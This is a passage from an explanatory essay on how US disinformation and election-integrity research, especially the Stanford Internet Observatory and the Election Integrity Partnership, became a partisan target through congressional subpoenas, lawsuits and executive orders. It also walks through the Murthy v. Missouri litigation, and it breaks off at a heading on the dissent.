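# How party politics changed research on threats to democracy, and what it means for research on AI and concentrated power

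## What this research was and how it became a party dispute

Research on online threats to American democracy is a loose field that grew quickly after the 2016 presidential election. Its researchers study attacks on voting systems, false stories about elections and public health, and how social media companies deal with them. At first, politicians in both parties supported the field. From about 2020, Republican politicians came to describe much of it as censorship, and by the end of 2025 the Secretary of State had declared the head of one research group deportable. This history matters for a younger field, AI power-concentration research, which studies how advanced AI could let a few people gain control over government or the economy, and how to prevent it. That field also deals with political power, and its warnings will do little good if only one party believes them.

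### Three lines of work

Election security means protecting voting machines, voter rolls, vote counting and official information from attack or error. Almost 10,000 state and local offices run American elections. Several federal agencies help them, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. Public budgets pay for most election security work, and officials and engineers do more of it than scholars.

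Disinformation research is the study of who makes false content, how it spreads and how it affects the people who see it. Scholars use "misinformation" for false or misleading content, whatever the intent of the person spreading it, and "disinformation" for such content spread to deceive. In platform integrity research, researchers outside the companies study how people manipulate platforms such as Facebook and how well the platforms' rules work. University labs, nonprofits and a few commercial firms did both kinds of research, often with the same staff. Their money came from federal science agencies such as the National Science Foundation and from private donors such as the Knight Foundation.

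Little of this research was new in 2016. The National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) traces the field to research on rumors in the 1940s, older writing on propaganda, and histories of how doubt spread about the link between smoking and lung cancer. Russia's interference in the 2016 election made the subject urgent. Russian operatives posed as Americans on social media, Russian military intelligence officers stole and leaked Democratic emails, and Russian hackers probed the election systems of several states. Election offices now had to defend their computers against a foreign state. The platforms had missed much of the campaign, and nobody outside them could measure how many people the fake accounts had reached.

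Funding for this research then grew. The National Academies searched an index covering more than 400 funding agencies for grants with the word "misinformation" in their title, abstract or keywords. The number of these grants stayed low from the mid-1990s to the early 2010s, climbed steeply from about 2017 and peaked in 2021. Twitter also made the research easier by letting outsiders collect its data in bulk, and nearly 30,000 articles relied on that access between 2006 and 2023.

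The field grew before scholars had agreed on what counts as misinformation. They still disagree about how inaccurate a claim must be, and whether intent matters. One of the National Academies' examples is a Washington Post headline, "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of COVID deaths". The headline was accurate but could mislead, because once most people have been vaccinated, most deaths can occur among them even if the vaccine works well. A scholar who classifies such a headline as misinformation is judging its framing, and readers who distrust the scholar won't accept that judgement.

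### What happens to a flagged post

Many of the later quarrels concern how social media posts are found, reported to platforms and reviewed. Suppose a user in a swing state posts a photograph of discarded envelopes and claims that poll workers are throwing away ballots. Another user, a county election official, a federal agency, or an academic searching public posts may notice the post and flag it, which means telling the platform that it may break the rules. The platform's trust and safety staff, who work to prevent abuse, fraud and other harm to users, then compare the post with the company's rules and decide what to do.

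Such decisions are called content moderation. The staff can leave the post alone, put a warning label on it, demote it so that fewer people see it, or delete it. They can also suspend or ban a user who keeps breaking the rules, as the law firm Faegre Drinker noted in *Supreme Court Decides Murthy v. Missouri*.

In 2020 four research organizations formed the Election Integrity Partnership to review suspicious stories before platforms decided how to handle them. The members were labs at Stanford and the University of Washington, the analysis firm Graphika, and a lab at the Atlantic Council, a think tank. Analysts opened a "ticket" for each story, whether they had found it themselves or an outside partner had sent it in. They had compared the rules of 15 platforms in four areas: interference with voting procedures, intimidation of voters, encouragement of fraud, and false claims that undermine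 trust in the result. In its final report, *The Long Fuse*, the partnership complained that platforms applied their policies inconsistently and that removals sometimes fed the belief that platforms were hiding the truth.

Platforms, not researchers or officials, decide whether to delete a post, but a company that the government regulates gives a complaint from the White House more weight than a tip from a graduate student. In a 2024 Supreme Court opinion quoted by the public radio station WFDD, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that officials had "played a role in at least some of the platforms' moderation choices", but that the platforms had their own reasons to moderate and often used their own judgement.

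### Whom the First Amendment binds

American constitutional law distinguishes between a government that bans a book and a company that deletes a post, though everyday talk about censorship does not. The First Amendment's guarantee of free speech "constrains governmental actors and protects private actors", as the U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). A private body can still come under the Amendment if it exercises a power that has traditionally belonged to the state alone, or if it acts as the government's agent. Merely providing a forum for other people's speech is not enough, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Online Content Moderation and Government Coercion*.

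The First Amendment protects platforms' moderation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explained in *SCOTUS Moody Ruling a Win for Online Platforms* (2024) that the Supreme Court relied on older cases, including one about a newspaper, to find that platforms have a right to select and arrange what users post. The Amendment does not bind Stanford, which is private like Facebook. It does bind the University of Washington, a state university, but scholars there have no more power than Stanford's to take down a post.

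A user whose post is removed therefore has no First Amendment claim against the platform alone and has to show that officials were behind the removal. That is why critics of the research have looked so hard for jawboning (informal government pressure on a private company to restrict speech) and for signs that university labs served as a channel for it. Researchers can also invoke the First Amendment in their own defense, because a lab's report is speech and the Amendment generally forbids viewpoint discrimination, in which the government treats speech differently depending on the opinion it expresses.

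### From a fact check to two executive orders

On May 26, 2020, Twitter put a fact-check notice on two posts in which President Trump had called mail-in ballots "substantially fraudulent". The company had never before questioned the accuracy of his posts. Trump replied that Twitter was interfering in the election, as DW reported in *Twitter gives Trump fact-check treatment* (2020). Twitter had introduced the underlying rule earlier that month to deal with false claims about the coronavirus, and health authorities were encouraging people to vote by mail so that they could keep their distance. Many people also assumed that higher turnout would help Democrats, so a notice about fraud in mail-in voting was unlikely to look neutral to both parties.

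Two days later Trump signed Executive Order 13925, which the Federal Register published as *Preventing Online Censorship* (2020). In it he accused platforms of "selective censorship" and compared them to a public square. The order's main legal target was Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for what users post and for removing material in good faith. Trump told the Commerce Department to ask regulators to interpret that protection more narrowly, agencies to report their spending on platform advertising, and the Justice Department to review platforms for viewpoint discrimination.

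The order was aimed at companies and barely mentioned researchers, but one clause told a working group under the Attorney General to collect information on platforms' reliance on outside organizations and individuals "with indicia of bias" to review content. President Biden revoked the order in May 2021.

By then the argument had spread to public health. During the pandemic, many scholars who had studied election rumors also studied vaccine rumors, and federal health officials were contacting platforms about posts they considered false. Those contacts, together with others from the White House, the FBI and CISA, led Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users to sue, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Murthy v. Missouri*. The disputed 2020 election did even more to make the research a party dispute. Attempts to delegitimize the result accounted for 72 percent of the tickets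 that the Election Integrity Partnership processed. Its analysts named partisan media outlets, influencers and political figures, "including President Trump and his family", as the main repeat spreaders of false and misleading stories. The parties had been able to agree about foreign interference, and the partnership itself urged Congress to write into law bipartisan recommendations from the Senate's inquiry into the 2016 election. But researchers were now studying American politicians and their supporters.

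After Trump left office, Republicans in Congress took over most of the effort. They shifted their focus from the platforms to the scholars, and a House subcommittee subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory.

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump signed Executive Order 14149, *Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship* (2025). In it, he wrote that the Biden administration had pressed companies to suppress speech "under the guise" of fighting misinformation, disinformation and "malinformation", a term for accurate information used to do harm. The order bars federal employees from using federal resources for conduct that would "unconstitutionally abridge" a citizen's speech. It also directs the Attorney General to investigate the government's conduct over the previous four years and recommend remedies.

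Read literally, it forbids only what the Constitution forbade already. Its practical force lay in the premise that fighting misinformation had been a pretext, since officials who accept that premise can treat a research grant as money for censorship. Legal and political experts quickly raised the worry that the administration would punish researchers, according to WBHM's *A White House order claims to end ‘censorship.’ What does that mean?*

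### What voters thought

The parties' voters had not always disagreed. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, has asked Americans several times whether the government, or technology companies, should restrict false information online even if that limits freedom of information. The percentages below come from its reports *Americans Favor Protecting Information Freedoms Over Government Steps to Restrict False News* (2018), *Most Americans favor restrictions on false information, violent content online* (2023) and *Support dips for U.S. government, tech companies restricting false or violent online* (2025).

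| Year | Government should act: Democrats | Government should act: Republicans | Companies should act: Democrats | Companies should act: Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 40 | about the same | 60 | 48 |
| 2023 | 70 | 39 | 81 | 48 |
| 2025 | 58 | 43 | 73 | 47 |

The gap between the parties on government action grew from almost nothing to 31 points in five years, then shrank to 15. Most of the change was among Democrats, though Republican views also hardened for a time. Pew Research Center's *More Americans now say government should take steps to restrict false information* (2021) shows that the share of Republicans who put freedom of information first rose from 60 percent in 2018 to 70 percent in 2021. By 2025 it had fallen to 55 percent. Pew also found that Democratic support for government action was highest under Biden and lowest under Trump, so some respondents seem to have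 been thinking about who would do the restricting.

These questions are about restrictions, and a person can oppose restrictions while trusting the research. Republican voters are also less united than Republican politicians. In an April 2026 poll of 1,000 registered voters, the Napolitan News Service (2026) found that 52 percent of Republicans worried more about the federal government deciding what is allowed, while 45 percent worried more about disinformation and fake news.

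### Two accounts of the same work

Critics said the field made the suppression of dissent look scholarly. In their account, officials could not lawfully silence Americans, so they pressed companies to do it, and "misinformation" became the label for whatever contradicted what Trump's 2025 order called "the Government's preferred narrative". The Federalist's name for this arrangement appears in the title of its 2025 article *A Trump Executive Order Could End The Government-Censorship Complex*. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in the 2024 Supreme Court case, wrote that senior officials had put "unrelenting pressure on Facebook to suppress Americans' free speech", as quoted by the National Constitution Center. The criticism rests on an older principle that free people should sort truth from falsehood for themselves. In a similar spirit, Clay Calvert's *Declining Support for Policing Online Falsities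 Buttresses an Executive Order*, published by AEI, described Republicans as readier to reject "paternalistic online intermeddling".

The researchers and their allies describe their work as ordinary scholarship about very powerful companies. They say they collect data, document falsehood and abuse, and publish findings that platforms are free to ignore. In their view, the censorship came later, when the government used subpoenas and then immigration law against people whose conclusions it disliked. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, holds that officials may dispute such findings but may not use threats to determine "which questions may be asked". Many on this side also defend contact between officials and platforms. The advocacy group Free Press argues that the government should be able to give companies facts about foreign interference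 or incitement to violence. Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026) that what one person considers content moderation, another considers censorship.

### Three routes to politicization

Research becomes politicized when people start to judge it by which party it seems to help. This can happen in at least three ways, and cases since 2020 usually involve more than one.

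Sometimes the findings reflect worse on one party than the other. If one party's leaders make most of the false claims about an election, an accurate count of those claims will embarrass that party. The partnership's list of repeat spreaders had this effect. A lab cannot remove the imbalance without hiding results, but it can check whether its choice of topics and definitions caused it.

Researchers can also take part in decisions. The partnership said it "helped to strengthen platform standards", and it saw the limited powers of federal agencies over domestic falsehoods as a "critical gap for non-governmental entities to fill". A critic can accept every finding in its report and still object to that role. This route depends most on what researchers choose to do, since a lab can study posts without flagging any.

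Another possible explanation is that politicians gain by attacking the work. An investigation brings attention and pleases supporters who already feel wronged, whatever the lab under investigation did. Misinformation researchers have faced records requests, lawsuits, subpoenas and online abuse, and the National Academies noted that climate scientists had faced similar challenges, even though their work did not involve reporting anyone's posts to Facebook. Such attacks can succeed without proving anything, through a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful speech or research for fear of punishment or cost. Some researchers and universities have already cut back or ended their work tracking online misinformation, and the National Academies expected that graduate students might choose other subjects.

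## The Stanford Internet Observatory and the Election Integrity Partnership

The best-known lab to face this kind of pressure was the Stanford Internet Observatory. Alex Stamos, a former Silicon Valley security executive, founded it in June 2019 to study how people misuse the internet. Its small staff worked on child safety and foreign propaganda as well as elections. Its critics focused mostly on two joint projects, the Election Integrity Partnership, which tracked false stories about the 2020 vote, and the Virality Project, which tracked rumors about COVID-19 vaccines. By the summer of 2024 the Observatory had lost its founding director and its research director. Its main academic partner, the Center for an Informed Public at the University of Washington, faced the same accusations and survived.

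### How the partnership started

The idea for the partnership came from four students whose volunteer internships at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, the Observatory had funded. Election officials could ask CISA for help against hackers, but they had nobody to assess false stories about their ballots that spread online. No federal agency had the job of correcting such stories, and the First Amendment would probably have kept law enforcement from acting on most of the ones Americans started. The students took the problem to the Observatory's leaders in early summer 2020. The organizers presented a plan to CISA on July 9 and formed the partnership on July 26, 100 days before the election.

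The Election Integrity Partnership was not a legal entity. It later described itself as a consortium "based on good-faith agreements" and advised anyone who repeated the experiment to consider something more formal. It also excluded claims about a candidate's character or conduct, so it had no part in how platforms treated the story of Hunter Biden's laptop. Many conservatives remember that treatment as the worst act of censorship of that year.

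### From tip to ticket to platform

About 120 analysts, many of them students, worked in four-hour shifts, each following a particular state or community. Each suspicious story got its own ticket in Jira, a program that companies use to track customer requests.

A junior analyst saved copies of the posts, checked that the story was in scope and looked for an existing fact-check from an election office, a news outlet or a fact-checking group. Analysts found one for about 42 percent of the tickets. The other stories had not been checked yet or could not be, as with rumors credited to a friend of a friend. A senior analyst then traced the story's origin and looked for signs of coordination or foreign involvement. Finally, a manager from one of the four organizations decided whether to keep watching, ask an election official if the claim was true, publish a blog post, or add a platform's representative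 to the ticket. Staff at Facebook, Google, Twitter, TikTok, Reddit and a few smaller companies had access to the system and could reply there. The rule was to add a platform only if a post seemed to break that platform's published policies.

One ticket from October 13, 2020 is typical of the more routine work. A civic group reported a Facebook post whose well-meant advice about marks on ballots was not correct in every state. An analyst found people copying the text word for word onto other platforms. A senior analyst added Facebook and Twitter to the ticket, and a manager alerted the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that could warn election offices. The ticket stayed open until the platforms had responded.

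The Center for Internet Security was also the main channel from officials to the partnership. It ran an information-sharing hub where state and local election offices could report false posts. The hub passed those reports to the platforms and to the partnership's ticket system, and a team at CISA helped with the reporting. Analysts then sent back their findings on how far a story had spread. The center supplied 101 tickets, or 16 percent of the total, while the four member organizations created 79 percent. The rest came from groups such as the NAACP and Common Cause, the Democratic National Committee, and the State Department's Global Engagement Center, whose job was countering foreign propaganda.

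Some of the officials' reports described plain crimes. One was about an email to Arizona voters, supposedly from a federal election agency, that linked to a fake voting site asking for Social Security and driver's license numbers. Nobody in either party has defended that sort of message. The later dispute was about the other tickets, most of which dealt with claims that the election was illegitimate.

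### What the platforms did with the reports

Between September 3 and November 19, 2020, the partnership processed 639 tickets within its scope, 142 of them on Election Day. Analysts added an outside organization to 363 of the 639, sometimes only to inform it. Platforms usually replied. TikTok answered 90 percent of the tickets it was added to, and Facebook answered 76 percent, the lowest rate among the four large companies.

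On December 7, 2020, the partnership used a program it had written to check what had happened to all 4,832 links listed in the tickets. The platforms had put a warning label on 21 percent of them. Another 13 percent were gone, and 1 percent sat behind a warning readers had to click through. By the partnership's count, platforms had therefore acted on 35 percent of the links. TikTok had removed 64 percent of the links reported to it.

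The count could be too high or too low. The program could not distinguish posts that a platform had deleted from posts that their authors had, and it could not detect whether a platform had quietly demoted a post. Even when a platform acted after a report, the report may not have been the cause, since the companies were looking for the same material themselves. Still, 65 percent of the links showed no visible change, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the platforms took orders from Stanford.

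### The charge of censorship by proxy

In late 2022 Elon Musk, Twitter's new owner, gave internal company documents to a handful of writers, including Matt Taibbi and Michael Shellenberger. Their articles, which became known as the Twitter Files, described a "censorship-industrial complex", an alliance of federal agencies, universities, nonprofits and platforms that suppressed Americans' speech. Representative Jim Jordan, an Ohio Republican who became chairman of the House Judiciary Committee in 2023, took up the idea in a series of hearings (Jahangir and Jackson, 2026, *Will a New Congress Ease the Pressure on Europe’s Digital Regulations?*).

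The legal argument is serious because officials may not have someone else suppress speech that they could not lawfully suppress themselves. CISA could not have ordered Twitter to delete an American's post about mail ballots, but it could encourage a university to build a system that accepted reports from officials, assessed them and passed them to Twitter with a scholar's endorsement. According to the partnership's own final report, the idea came from CISA interns, and the organizers consulted the agency before they launched and cited the limits on federal power as a reason for the project. In a July 2020 email that the committee later published, the director of the Atlantic Council's lab told colleagues that the partners had set up the project at CISA's request.

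The committee released its main report on the partnership in November 2023, along with several hundred tickets that had not been public. According to The Maine Wire, a conservative news site, the committee found that the tickets had targeted "true information, jokes, and political opinions", especially those of conservatives. Those reported included Donald Trump, Senator Thom Tillis, the commentators Sean Hannity and Candace Owens, and the satire site the Babylon Bee. In September 2020, posts alleging that thousands of ballots had turned up in a California dumpster disappeared within about an hour of a ticket. A user whose post disappeared this way could not find out that a student or a county official had reported it, and so could not respond.

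By the summer of 2023, Jordan's House Judiciary Committee had already concluded that large platforms had moderated content based on the Jira tickets and other information from Stanford staff. It announced in *Chairman Jordan Presses Stanford on Subpoena Compliance for Censorship Investigation* (2023) that documents confirmed this.

Critics similarly accused the Virality Project of treating true accounts of vaccine side effects as something for platforms to suppress. The project did study rumors that nobody could yet confirm or disprove, and it asked platforms which categories of these rumors they wanted to hear about.

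### The researchers' reply

The researchers answered that they had no power over anyone's posts and had never acted for the government. In a public statement during the 2022 election season, the Election Integrity Partnership wrote that CISA had sent it no examples of misinformation and that it had reported nothing to platforms on CISA's behalf. During the 2020 election, Trump was president, his appointee ran CISA, and his administration's lawyers had reviewed and approved the agency's relationship with the partnership.

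The partnership had also invited both national party committees to send in reports. The Republican committee did not answer the partnership's message of July 28, 2020. The Democratic committee sent four reports, one of which led Facebook to suspend an advertisement that falsely claimed completed ballots had been thrown out. One case worked in Trump's favor. The NAACP passed on threatening emails that appeared to have been sent on Trump's behalf by the Proud Boys, a far-right group. Analysts found that a related video of supposed ballot fraud was staged, and they reported this to CISA. Federal officials soon attributed the campaign to Iran.

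The Observatory responded more fully in March 2023, in *Background on the SIO's Projects on Social Media*. It pointed out that the partnership was nearly two years older than the Disinformation Governance Board, a short-lived Homeland Security body that critics said the partnership had replaced. It denied asking platforms to remove posts about vaccine side effects. It also wrote that the partnership had told platforms when posts broke their rules but "did not make recommendations" about what to do.

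That last denial is wrong, because in some of the tickets the committee published, analysts recommended that platforms remove or label posts. The statement about CISA is also narrower than it may sound, since another federal body, the State Department's Global Engagement Center, filed tickets. The partnership would have been easier to defend if it had published its tickets in 2021 instead of leaving Congress to do it.

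But contact and recommendations are not enough to support the larger charge, which requires that officials directed the work or forced the platforms to act. The record of the tickets doesn't fit either claim well. Analysts found most of the stories themselves, state and local offices supplied most of the official reports, and companies took no visible action on most of the links. Trump's own appointees were also involved, which makes it hard to see the project as a Democratic plot but doesn't answer the constitutional objection, which applies to officials of any party. The Supreme Court left the broader constitutional question open in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), holding that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not shown an injury that the defendants had caused and a court could remedy.

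### What the 22 million tweets were

Taibbi wrote that the partnership had "succeeded in getting nearly 22 million tweets labeled" before the 2020 vote, as Election Law Blog recorded. That number, the most widely repeated in the dispute, is wrong. A related claim was that the partnership worked with a government body to eliminate millions of tweets.

The number comes from a chapter on how stories spread in the partnership's final report. After the election, researchers set out to measure how much discussion each of 153 incidents had caused. Analysts had either ranked these incidents as high priority or seen them spread widely on Twitter. The researchers already had 859 million tweets about the election, gathered between August 15 and December 12, 2020, and they used three methods to find the ones connected with the incidents.

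| How the researchers found the tweets | Number |
|---|---|
| Tweets named in a ticket, with their retweets, quotations and replies | 5,888,771 |
| Tweets containing a link recorded in a ticket | 1,094,115 |
| Tweets found by searching for keywords within a set period | 14,914,478 |
| Total | 21,897,364 |

The tweet total measures how much people discussed these stories. More than two thirds of the tweets were included because they contained certain words at a certain time. The false story that Dominion voting machines had switched votes accounts for 7.2 million of them. The total includes tweets from people correcting a story as well as from people who believed it, and one claim, about ballots filled in beforehand in China, spread further on the left than on the right only because so many people on the left were debunking it. Much of the material also dates from after the election, so it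 could not have been labeled before the vote.

The partnership identified 2,890 tweets as possible violations of Twitter's rules, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory. That is about one for every 7,600 tweets in the larger count, and Twitter decided against acting on many of them. A critic could fairly object that 2,890 understates the effect, because everyone who sees a retweet of a popular labeled tweet also sees the label. But that would be a reason to count the people who saw the tweets Twitter labeled, not the 15 million tweets that turned up in a keyword search.

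When the television host Mehdi Hasan confronted Taibbi with this and other errors on air, Taibbi conceded some of them, then went back to Twitter and repeated the claim about millions of labeled tweets. University of Washington researchers have since helped compile a larger collection. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Release Comprehensive Twitter Dataset of False Claims About the 2020 Election* describes more than 49 million tweets connected with 456 stories. This count also doesn't measure how many tweets anyone reported.

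### Two years of pressure

The attacks on the partnership began before the Twitter Files. In October 2022 Poynter (2022), a journalism institute that publishes fact-checks, examined an Instagram post by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. He claimed that the "Biden regime" had paid the partnership's members more than $12 million and that the partnership had put him on an "enemies list". But foundations had paid for most of the 2020 work. In August 2021 the National Science Foundation awarded the Stanford and Washington researchers $3 million for research on how to study rumors quickly. Stanford's share was $748,437 over five years. By the time of Starbuck's post, members of the team, which included students, were receiving threatening messages.

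Jordan's congressional committee then asked the Observatory to provide documents voluntarily and, by the committee's account, the Observatory refused. The committee issued a subpoena on April 12, 2023. Its staff spoke twice by telephone with Stanford's lawyer in May, and on June 1 Jordan (2023) wrote to the lawyer that Stanford's document production so far was inadequate. He set a deadline of 5 p.m. on June 14 and warned that the committee might otherwise turn to "one or more enforcement mechanisms".

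The committee also questioned researchers in private. Its staff told Kate Starbird, who helped lead the Washington team, that she was not under oath but that false answers could lead to criminal prosecution. They also asked her not to discuss the interview with outsiders. The House Judiciary Committee later published the transcript itself. In the interview, Starbird said that if she had children she "would no longer be doing this work", and that her students were worried about what they saw happening to her.

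The committee's demands also covered undergraduates and graduate students, and it published some of their names. Conservative groups sued the Observatory and its researchers three times, alleging that they had colluded with the government to censor speech. One suit, *Hines v. Stamos*, went to a federal court in Louisiana. Stanford spent millions of dollars defending its staff and students, according to Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled*. Such suits can be expensive to defend even when they fail. In July 2026, Techdirt reported that a court had dismissed a censorship suit against disinformation researchers, a ruling Techdirt considered three years too late.

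Only a dozen or so prominent researchers had been named in lawsuits, but the effects reached other scholars too. For *What the Fate of the Stanford Internet Observatory Means for Disinformation Research*, Jackson (2024) interviewed researchers and funders and found that some academics had shelved finished work after their universities warned that they might not pay for a legal defense. Foundations set up a fund to provide free legal advice, and most people who turned to it wanted help with threats of litigation.

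### Did Stanford close the Observatory?

Stamos left the director's post in November 2023. The research director, Renée DiResta, left in early June 2024 after Stanford did not renew her contract. Another employee's contract ran out that month, and managers told others on the eight-person team to look for new jobs. Platformer, a newsletter about technology companies, reported all this in mid-June and added that the lab would do no research on the 2024 election or later ones. Jordan posted "Free speech wins again!" the next day. National Review reported that he also wrote to the Observatory's lawyer to insist that the lab still hand over everything the subpoena covered before it closed.

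Stanford disputed the story. The Stanford Internet Observatory wrote on its website that the university "has not shut down or dismantled SIO as a result of outside pressure". Stamos had stepped back for personal reasons, and the founding grants would soon run out. Jeff Hancock, a communication professor who already ran Stanford's Social Media Lab, would lead what remained. The observatory would continue its child safety work, the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, an annual research conference, a group that shares teaching materials, and some research on the psychology of misinformation around the 2024 election.

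The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Platformer had also reported that the journal, the conference and the child safety work would survive, and said Stanford might keep the name. The observatory lost the part that had drawn the attacks, a standing team that watched an election as it happened and reported posts to platforms. The child safety work was never the target, and it had recently produced important findings about abuse images on social media and in AI training data.

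The cause is harder to establish. New labs often struggle when their first grants expire, and the Observatory's operating money came chiefly from two donors, Craig Newmark Philanthropies and the Hewlett Foundation. But funders and researchers told Jackson that foundations were still willing to pay for this kind of work and that universities had become reluctant to ask. Jackson blamed Stanford more than the donors or Congress. The article openly sympathized with the researchers, and it appeared in Tech Policy Press, which disclosed that DiResta sat on its board. Even so, Jackson's account fits the sequence of events. A lab that has cost its university millions in legal fees is hard to raise money for, so the expiring grants and the outside pressure were probably not separate causes.

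### Why the Washington center survived

The University of Washington's center opened half a year after the Observatory and had an equal part in the 2020 project. Its researchers faced the same accusations, congressional interviews and threats. When the *Washington Post* described the field in September 2023 as buckling, Starbird replied, "We're not buckling and won't be bullied." The center later studied rumors about the 2024 election.

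The two groups differed most clearly in who ran them. Starbird, Emma Spiro and Jevin West, all professors, founded the Washington center and led its work on the partnership. Professors oversaw Stanford's team, but Stamos and a staff on contracts, several of them from industry, ran it day to day. A university can end a research manager's job by letting a contract lapse, but removing a tenured professor for unpopular findings is far harder. A professor who stays can keep a research program going through a bad year with a few students.

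The University of Washington center had more sources of funding. It listed the Newmark, Omidyar, Knight and Hewlett philanthropies as supporters of its 2020 project, and some of its researchers also drew on federal science grants, a university health initiative and Microsoft. The work could have survived the loss of any one donor. But critics could present the federal grants as government payment for censorship, and a hostile administration could withdraw them.

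Public records law should have made work harder for the Washington center than for the Stanford group. A state university has to answer requests for its employees' emails, while Stanford, as a private institution, does not. Jackson counted such requests among the burdens that had slowed researchers down. The Washington center survived anyway, so protection from these requests can't explain why one group lasted and the other did not. It may even have helped that the Washington researchers had to assume from the start that strangers would read their messages, but this is a guess.

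It is harder to judge from outside how much the universities' backing mattered. Both universities defended their researchers in public, and Stanford spent heavily on their legal defense. The visible difference is that the University of Washington's professors kept their program, while Stanford moved its lab under a professor with other interests. With only two cases, nobody can say which of these differences was decisive. The form of employment seems the most likely, because it determined who could leave or be let go when money and patience ran short.

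### New demands on Stanford since 2025

The committee remained interested in Stanford after the election work ended. In late September 2025 the university's Cyber Policy Center, which Hancock headed by then, hosted a roundtable on how governments enforce online safety rules. Officials from the European Union, Brazil and Australia attended. On October 22 Jordan wrote to Hancock demanding documents, emails and text messages about the roundtable and about what Public, a site that carries Shellenberger's work, called the center's "foreign censorship scheme".

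Jordan explained his reasoning in a separate letter to Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner (2026), which later released it. He called the meeting a "censorship roundtable" where foreign officials who had targeted American speech could work together. He also objected that academics from Hancock's Social Media Lab had agreed to support the regulator's work. In 2023 Jordan had accused Stanford of helping American officials get around the First Amendment, but he now accused it of helping foreign officials, whom the First Amendment does not bind.

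House Republicans elected Jordan as their leader on November 10, 2026, after losing seats in the midterm elections. He will therefore give up the committee chairmanship from which he ran the investigation. Jahangir and Jackson left open whether the campaign would continue without him as chairman.

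## The court cases over government pressure on platforms

Two lawsuits tested the charge of censorship by proxy. In *Missouri v. Biden*, which reached the Supreme Court as *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five social media users sued federal officials. In *Hines v. Stamos*, two of the same users sued the researchers behind the Election Integrity Partnership and the Virality Project. Terry Doughty, a federal judge in Louisiana appointed by Trump, heard both cases and at first sided with the plaintiffs in both. They later lost on standing, because they could not connect the restrictions on their posts to anything the defendants had done. Even so, the government settled the first case on terms that the suit's supporters celebrated, and the researchers spent more than three years fighting the second.

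### When a request becomes coercion

American officials may criticize a company and ask it to change its mind, even angrily, but they may not threaten to punish it for carrying speech they dislike. The Supreme Court set out that rule in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) and repeated it in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). If officials make such a threat, courts treat the company's resulting decision as the government's own.

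Courts distinguish persuasion from coercion by looking at how much power the officials have over the company, what they said, and how the company reacted, according to Justice Samuel Alito's summary of the test in the Supreme Court's *Murthy* case. In *Vullo*, the NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's insurance regulator told Lloyd's executives she would be "less interested" in punishing the company's violations if it stopped doing business with the NRA. If the allegation is true, this was plainly coercion. President Theodore Roosevelt acted lawfully in 1906 when he called muckraking journalists "one of the most potent forces for evil" and urged them to tell the truth, because he threatened no action against them.

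Most contacts between officials and platforms are harder to classify. CISA, for example, forwarded reports of election falsehoods with a notice that it would neither reward nor penalize a company for its response. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, still found that CISA had probably gone too far. It relied on a second test, "significant encouragement", which requires no threat. Under that test, the government is responsible for a company's decision if it exercises "active, meaningful control" over that decision, for instance by becoming entangled in how the company makes it. This test poses a greater risk to researchers than the coercion test, because a project that exchanges reports with both officials and platforms can look like entanglement even if nobody makes a threat.

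### From Louisiana to the Supreme Court

Missouri and Louisiana sued in May 2022, and the five users joined them that August. Three were doctors who had questioned lockdowns and mandates. The others were Jim Hoft, who owns the website Gateway Pundit, and Jill Hines, who campaigned against mask and vaccine mandates in Louisiana.

On July 4, 2023, Doughty issued a preliminary injunction, an order that binds defendants while a case continues. He found that officials at the White House, the Surgeon General's Office, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the FBI and CISA had probably coerced platforms or significantly encouraged them to suppress posts. His order barred these officials and some others from "urging, encouraging, pressuring, or inducing in any manner" the removal of protected speech, so even a polite request to take down a post could have violated it.

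The Fifth Circuit narrowed the order that fall. It dropped the State Department and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, and it replaced Doughty's list of prohibited actions with a ban on coercing or significantly encouraging platforms to suppress protected speech. But it agreed with him that the remaining agencies had probably violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court then suspended the injunction and took the case.

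### What the Court decided

On June 26, 2024, the Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit by six votes to three. Justice Barrett's majority opinion held that no plaintiff had standing to seek an injunction. Because the plaintiffs wanted protection from future pressure, not damages for past removals, they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict the speech of at least one of them in response to the actions of at least one defendant.

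The evidence linking officials to particular removals was thin. Barrett wrote that neither lower court had made specific findings about what caused any single moderation decision. A plaintiff needed to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform restricted the plaintiff's posts on it. Martin Kulldorff, one of the doctors, complained about Twitter and LinkedIn, but his evidence concerned Facebook, and nothing in the record showed that the White House had ever contacted LinkedIn. Hoft blamed FBI warnings about hacked material for Twitter's action against a post with photographs of Hunter Biden, but Twitter had applied its rule against sharing intimate images without consent, and Hoft's brother had written the post. Hoft also cited a CISA spreadsheet, which showed that the Election Integrity Partnership, not CISA, had reported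 a Gateway Pundit article to Twitter. The spreadsheet did not show whether Twitter acted on the report.

Hines had the best evidence, since at least one of her restricted posts roughly matched a subject the CDC had raised with Facebook. But Facebook had begun reducing the reach of her pages in October 2020, before the White House contacted the company about COVID posts. By the time she sued, the officials' messages on the subject had "slowed to a trickle". An injunction against the officials would also have left Facebook free to keep enforcing its own rules.

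Barrett wrote that many of Doughty's findings "unfortunately appear to be clearly erroneous". Doughty had found, for example, that Twitter created a streamlined process for "censorship requests" from the White House, but the document he cited was about an account impersonating President Biden's granddaughter.

The Court did not decide whether any official had violated the First Amendment or whether the Fifth Circuit had used the right tests, so the law on encouragement without threats remains unsettled. It sent the case back to the lower courts. First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* mistakenly describes this outcome as a dismissal.

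### The dissent

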